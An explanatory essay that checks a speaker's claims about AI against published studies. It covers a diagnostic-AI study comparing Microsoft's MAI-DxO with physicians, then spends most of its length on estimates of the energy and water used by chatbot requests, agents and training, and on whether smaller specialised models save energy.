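Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presents a study, published in Science on 22 October 2026, that directly compares the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with a group of generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before naming a disease. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36%. (In Microsoft's first test of the system, in June 2025, the physicians worked without references and got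 only about 20% right.) On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Microsoft was testing its own product, and simulated patients are not confused and do not leave out much of their history, as real ones may. Specialists would also do better than generalists on the rare diseases. Even so, the 33-point gap on the more typical cases is too large to be explained by the choice of cases.

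An error rate of 20% on emergencies is alarming taken alone, and the checking rule calls for a check when a life is at stake. But a physician from this study who overruled the system at every disagreement would lower the accuracy from 80% to 47%, so a further laboratory test or a specialist's opinion would be a better check.

The study also supports Julia in part, because MAI-DxO is more specialised than a plain chatbot. As Microsoft described it in 2025, the software has a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge each other, and it beat the same models working alone. But the specialisation is more in its procedure than in its data. The medical knowledge came from large general models, the kind of system Julia told Delano there was no point in building.

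Julia's advice is sound for a lawyer about to file a brief, and will remain so as models improve, because opening the cited case takes little effort and almost never misleads. It is much less helpful to a patient who has an unexplained fever and whose only available doctor is a generalist, because Julia compares the chatbot with the truth, while the patient has to choose between sources that can both be wrong.

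## How much energy and water generative AI uses: Julia's figures tested

According to the attendee's notes, Julia said at the Franklin school that data centres use a lot of electricity, which causes carbon dioxide emissions, and that much of their cooling water evaporates. He said that 10 to 30 ChatGPT requests use 1.5 litres of water, and that a Google search uses 10 to 1,000 times fewer resources than a general generative system. He recommended models that are "more frugal" because they are specialised. The notes contain no figure for training.

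Julia is right that data centres use a lot of electricity and water. His water figure is much too high for an ordinary chatbot question, though not for some of the longer jobs people now give to AI.

### What the figures count

Researchers usually give a request's energy use in watt-hours (Wh). A 10-watt lamp uses 10 Wh in an hour. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy used by AI tasks and adjusted them so that they all cover the servers and the data centre's cooling and power conversion.

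| Task | Typical energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting one text into a category, with a small model | 0.0023 | 0.0011–0.0034 |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Answer with long written-out reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |

An agent is a program that finishes a job by calling a model many times and using other software. The agent figure is among the least certain because it comes from one analyst's own usage logs. The figure for short answers is much more certain, because five estimates for the standard version of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a typical large model in commercial use, all fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh.

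The lowest of the five figures is Google's measurement. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory around them 0.06, and idle standby machines and building overhead 0.02 each. When the researchers counted only the chips, in Google's most efficient data centres, they got 0.10 Wh. A few very long requests hardly affect a median, so multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would understate Google's total.

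Emissions depend on how electricity is generated as well as how much is used. Elsworth and colleagues put the median prompt at 0.03 grams of CO₂ equivalent, but they take into account the clean power Google buys, which lowers the emission rate to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. The grids that supplied its data centres averaged 345 grams. At that rate, the same prompt emits about 0.09 grams, three times as much.

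Training uses energy in addition to what the model uses to answer requests, and the amount per request falls as the model answers more of them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, use an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed the first ChatGPT. They assume 4 Wh per request, so training took as much energy as about 320 million requests. ChatGPT handles some 2.5 billion requests a day, according to a figure quoted by Gangloff (2026) in *Impacts environnementaux du numérique, focus sur l'IA*. At that rate, it would handle 320 million in about three hours.

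Newer models need far more training. If training one took 100 times as much energy as training GPT-3, and the model then served all of ChatGPT's requests for a year, training would add 0.14 Wh to each request, less than half the energy of answering it. Failed experiments and abandoned models would add more, and companies rarely disclose them. Gilbert (2025) therefore argues in *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?* that the public needs figures on model development more than advice about individual use.

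A company with fewer users spreads its energy and water use over fewer requests. In its life-cycle study *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), the French developer Mistral AI estimates that training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. At the study's rate per answer, about six billion answers would use the same amount.

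### The water figure

Julia's 1.5 litres for 10 to 30 requests comes to between 50 and 150 millilitres each. His most likely source is the paper by Li and colleagues, who estimated that GPT-3 consumes a half-litre bottle of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses, or 10 to 50 ml each. They calculated the water for one request as

$$\text{water} = e\,(w_{\text{site}} + \text{PUE} \times w_{\text{power}})$$

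Here $e$ is the energy the servers use, $w_{\text{site}}$ is the water evaporated at the data centre per kilowatt-hour, and $w_{\text{power}}$ is the water that power stations consume per kilowatt-hour. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its servers use. With the averages for Microsoft's American data centres, the result is

$$0.004 \times (0.55 + 1.17 \times 3.14) \approx 0.0169 \text{ litres}$$

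or 16.9 ml, of which only 2.2 ml is for cooling the data centre. Results vary widely by location, from 7 ml in Ireland to 47.5 ml in Washington State. Even Julia's lowest figure, 50 ml, is above the highest of these. The common large water bottle in France holds 1.5 litres, so the half-litre bottle may simply have grown in the retelling.

There were good reasons to suspect that 16.9 ml was too low. Li and colleagues called it conservative and pointed to a test in which Falcon-180B, an open model about the size of GPT-3, used about 16 Wh per request. With that figure, their formula gives 68 ml, which is within Julia's range. Mistral AI reported 45 ml for a 400-token answer, or about 33 answers for 1.5 litres, close to the lower end of Julia's claim. But Mistral AI's figure includes water used to manufacture servers, while Julia was describing water that evaporates during cooling.

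Google's measurement is far lower, at 0.26 ml per median prompt. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, points out that this figure covers only cooling water. Adding the water used to generate the electricity, at the American average of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour, brings the total to about 1 ml.

| Estimate | Water per request (ml) | Cooling | Power generation | Making hardware |
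|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julia, ChatGPT | 50–150 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-3, American average | 16.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-3, cooling only | 2.2 | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral Large 2, 400 tokens | 45 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini, median prompt | 0.26 | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini, with American power generation | about 1 | Yes | Yes | No |

The GPT-3 water estimate is still about 17 times the Gemini one when both cooling and power generation are counted. Nearly all of that gap comes from the difference in estimated energy use, since 4 Wh is about 17 times 0.24 Wh. The choice of which water to count also matters, but it does not explain Julia's figure. If only cooling water is counted, as his explanation implies, his range is about 190 to 580 times Google's measurement.

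OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similarly low figure for ChatGPT in June 2025, about 0.3 ml of water and 0.34 Wh for an average query, without explaining what it covered. More recently, he said that about 38,000 requests use as much water as one almond. 24matins' *L'empreinte hydrique de ChatGPT pourrait être très différente selon les calculs* (2026) accepts the order of magnitude but says estimates depend on whether they include the water used to generate electricity. At 0.3 ml each, 38,000 requests would use about 11 litres, compared with 1,900 to 5,700 litres at Julia's rate.

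Companies have an interest in publishing low numbers, so Julia's figure is worth checking another way. At 2.5 billion requests a day, 50 to 150 ml per request would add up to 46 to 137 billion litres a year. Google's own data centres evaporated about 23 billion litres of cooling water in 2023 for all its services, including search, YouTube and email, according to the company report that Li and colleagues cite. ChatGPT would therefore need two to six times as much, which is very hard to believe.

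The figure would have been closer a year or two earlier. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Gemini's median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, so it must have been about 8 Wh in May 2024. A data centre and the power stations supplying it consume about 3.6 litres of water per kilowatt-hour at US averages, so that prompt would have used about 29 ml.

Julia also said, correctly, that water use depends on how complex the request is. At the same 3.6 litres per kWh, a short chat answer uses about 1.2 ml of water, a reasoning answer 17 ml, and a task given to a coding agent about half a litre. Bahi's figure for a whole session with such an agent is 321 Wh, or 1.2 litres, which is close to the amount Julia gave for 10 to 30 requests.

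### Ten times a Google search

Ten to one, the lower end of Julia's second ratio, is a common claim. The French site Enerzine attributes it to the International Energy Agency (IEA). CESE's *Impacts de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), an opinion by the advisory assembly that represents French civil society, traces it to Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2023.

The tenfold figure comes from a remark about money that Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, made to Reuters in February 2023. He said an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Later that year the researcher Alex de Vries combined this with Google's 2009 statement that a search used 0.3 Wh, and got about 3 Wh for a chatbot request. De Vries found support in an analyst's estimate that ChatGPT's servers used 564 megawatt-hours a day for 195 million requests, or 2.9 Wh each. Dividing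 3 Wh by 0.3 Wh to show that a chatbot uses ten times as much energy as a search is therefore partly circular, because the 3 Wh figure was calculated from Hennessy's guess.

Later estimates changed the figure for a chatbot request. In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a typical ChatGPT request uses about 0.3 Wh, assuming newer chips and a model that uses only part of its network for each token. By Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh or Google's of 0.24 Wh, a chat answer uses about as much energy as a search.

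But the energy figure for a plain search, the denominator of the ratio, is still from 2009. If a plain search now takes a tenth of the energy it took then, the ratio is back to about ten. The true ratio for a short answer could reasonably be anywhere from one to ten or somewhat more, but the amount of energy is small in absolute terms. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of the agency's 2026 report, estimates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, under 1% of what data centres use. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.

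It takes a much larger job, such as a whole coding session, to use roughly 1,000 times as much energy as the 2009 search. A reasoning answer uses about 16 times as much, a short video about 400 times and a coding-agent task 500 times. Agent tasks vary widely, however. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, describes benchmark tasks that make four to six calls to a model and use between several and tens of watt-hours. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) describes single requests that may set off 50 calls in the background.

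Julia's upper figure is therefore possible, but it compares different kinds of work. No search could do what an agent does when it spends an hour repairing a program, so it would be fairer to compare the agent's energy use with that of a programmer's computer and office over the hours the same repair would take. Someone who hears "up to 1,000 times a Google search" will probably think of asking ChatGPT a question instead of googling it, and for that use the figure is at least several dozen times too high.

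### Why the total rises while each request gets cheaper

Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of the agency's 2025 report, projected about 945 TWh for 2030. The 2026 update gives 485 TWh for 2025 and 950 TWh for 2030, or about 3% of world demand.

These totals include streaming, email, banking and everything else that data centres do. The IEA says that consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025 and will triple by 2030. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the agency, shows conventional centres growing by 40% over the same period. If $A$ is the present use of the AI-focused centres and $C$ that of the others, then

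$$A + C = 485 \qquad 3A + 1.4\,C = 950$$

which gives about 170 TWh for AI-focused centres in 2025 and 510 TWh in 2030. Because the IEA rounds its growth rates, these are approximate, but they fit with an estimate by the consultancy Gartner, quoted by Bahi, that AI servers account for 31% of 565 TWh in 2026. AI would then use about 0.6% of the world's electricity now and a little over half of all data-centre electricity by 2030.

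At 0.34 Wh each, 2.5 billion ordinary chat requests a day use 0.31 TWh a year, about 0.2% of the 170 TWh. The rest goes to training; longer jobs such as reasoning, video and agents; and the many AI systems that people never chat with. Julia's concern about data centres is justified, but counting chatbot questions is a poor way to explain it.

The IEA reports that energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while the main providers' active users tripled in a year. Suppose someone asks for 20 short answers a day, which takes 6.8 Wh. A year later, every task needs a tenth of the energy, so the same answers take 0.68 Wh, but this person now also gives an agent one task a day, which takes 15 Wh instead of 150. Their daily use has still risen to 15.7 Wh, 2.3 times the original amount. If the number of such users also triples, their total use is about seven times as high.

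Agents could greatly increase total energy use if each task keeps using as much energy as it does today. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each used 20 short answers and ten agent tasks a day, this would require an average of 63 gigawatts, about as much as all the world's data centres in 2026. The figure illustrates scale and is not a forecast, and shortages of grid connections, transformers and memory chips are slowing construction. But the calculation shows why better efficiency alone may not reduce total energy use. The French environment agency ADEME has called for better measurement and for control over the growth in uses, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Impacts environnementaux de l'IA générative, les principaux enseignements de l'avis de l'Ademe*.

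### Whether smaller, specialised models save energy

Smaller models do generally use less energy. Mistral AI found that a model ten times bigger has roughly ten times the impact for the same number of tokens. Bahi collected measurements of open models, which range from about 0.03 Wh per response for a model with eight billion parameters (the internal numbers set in training) to 1.9 Wh for much larger ones. The savings are greatest when a job doesn't need a general language model. Sorting a customer's message into "complaint" or "praise" with a small dedicated model takes about 0.0023 Wh, and a short chat answer takes about 150 times as much. Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell found in *Power Hungry Processing* (2024) that general generative models used far more energy than task-specific ones on the same tasks, even when the models were similar in size.

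However, PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital platforms, tested whether a model's number of parameters can stand in for its energy use and concluded that the two are not equivalent. One reason is that answers vary in length. An 8-billion-parameter model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning does more arithmetic than an 80-billion-parameter model that answers in 400.

Token counts are not a reliable guide to energy use either. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) measured the chips' energy use while models worked through standard tests. Ranking the models by how many tokens they generated put 18 to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. Buyers who want a system that uses little energy need to measure it on their own task.

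Neither of Julia's two methods of specialisation, fine-tuning and retrieval, saves energy by itself. Fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a large model fine-tuned on repair manuals uses as much energy per token as before. It saves energy only if it makes a smaller model good enough to replace a larger one. Retrieval can raise consumption, because the model has to process the retrieved passages as well as the question. In Bahi's database, a chat that draws on about 10,000 tokens of documents uses 2.9 Wh, 8.5 times as much as a short answer. A more reliable answer may well justify the extra energy, but Julia's advice on accuracy can therefore conflict with his advice on frugality.

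Developers of general chatbots have also adopted much of what he recommends. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction in energy per prompt to improvements in the models. Google uses designs that activate only part of a large model for each token, and it trains small models to imitate large ones. The small models use a fraction of the energy to answer users, but Google still has to build the large models they imitate.
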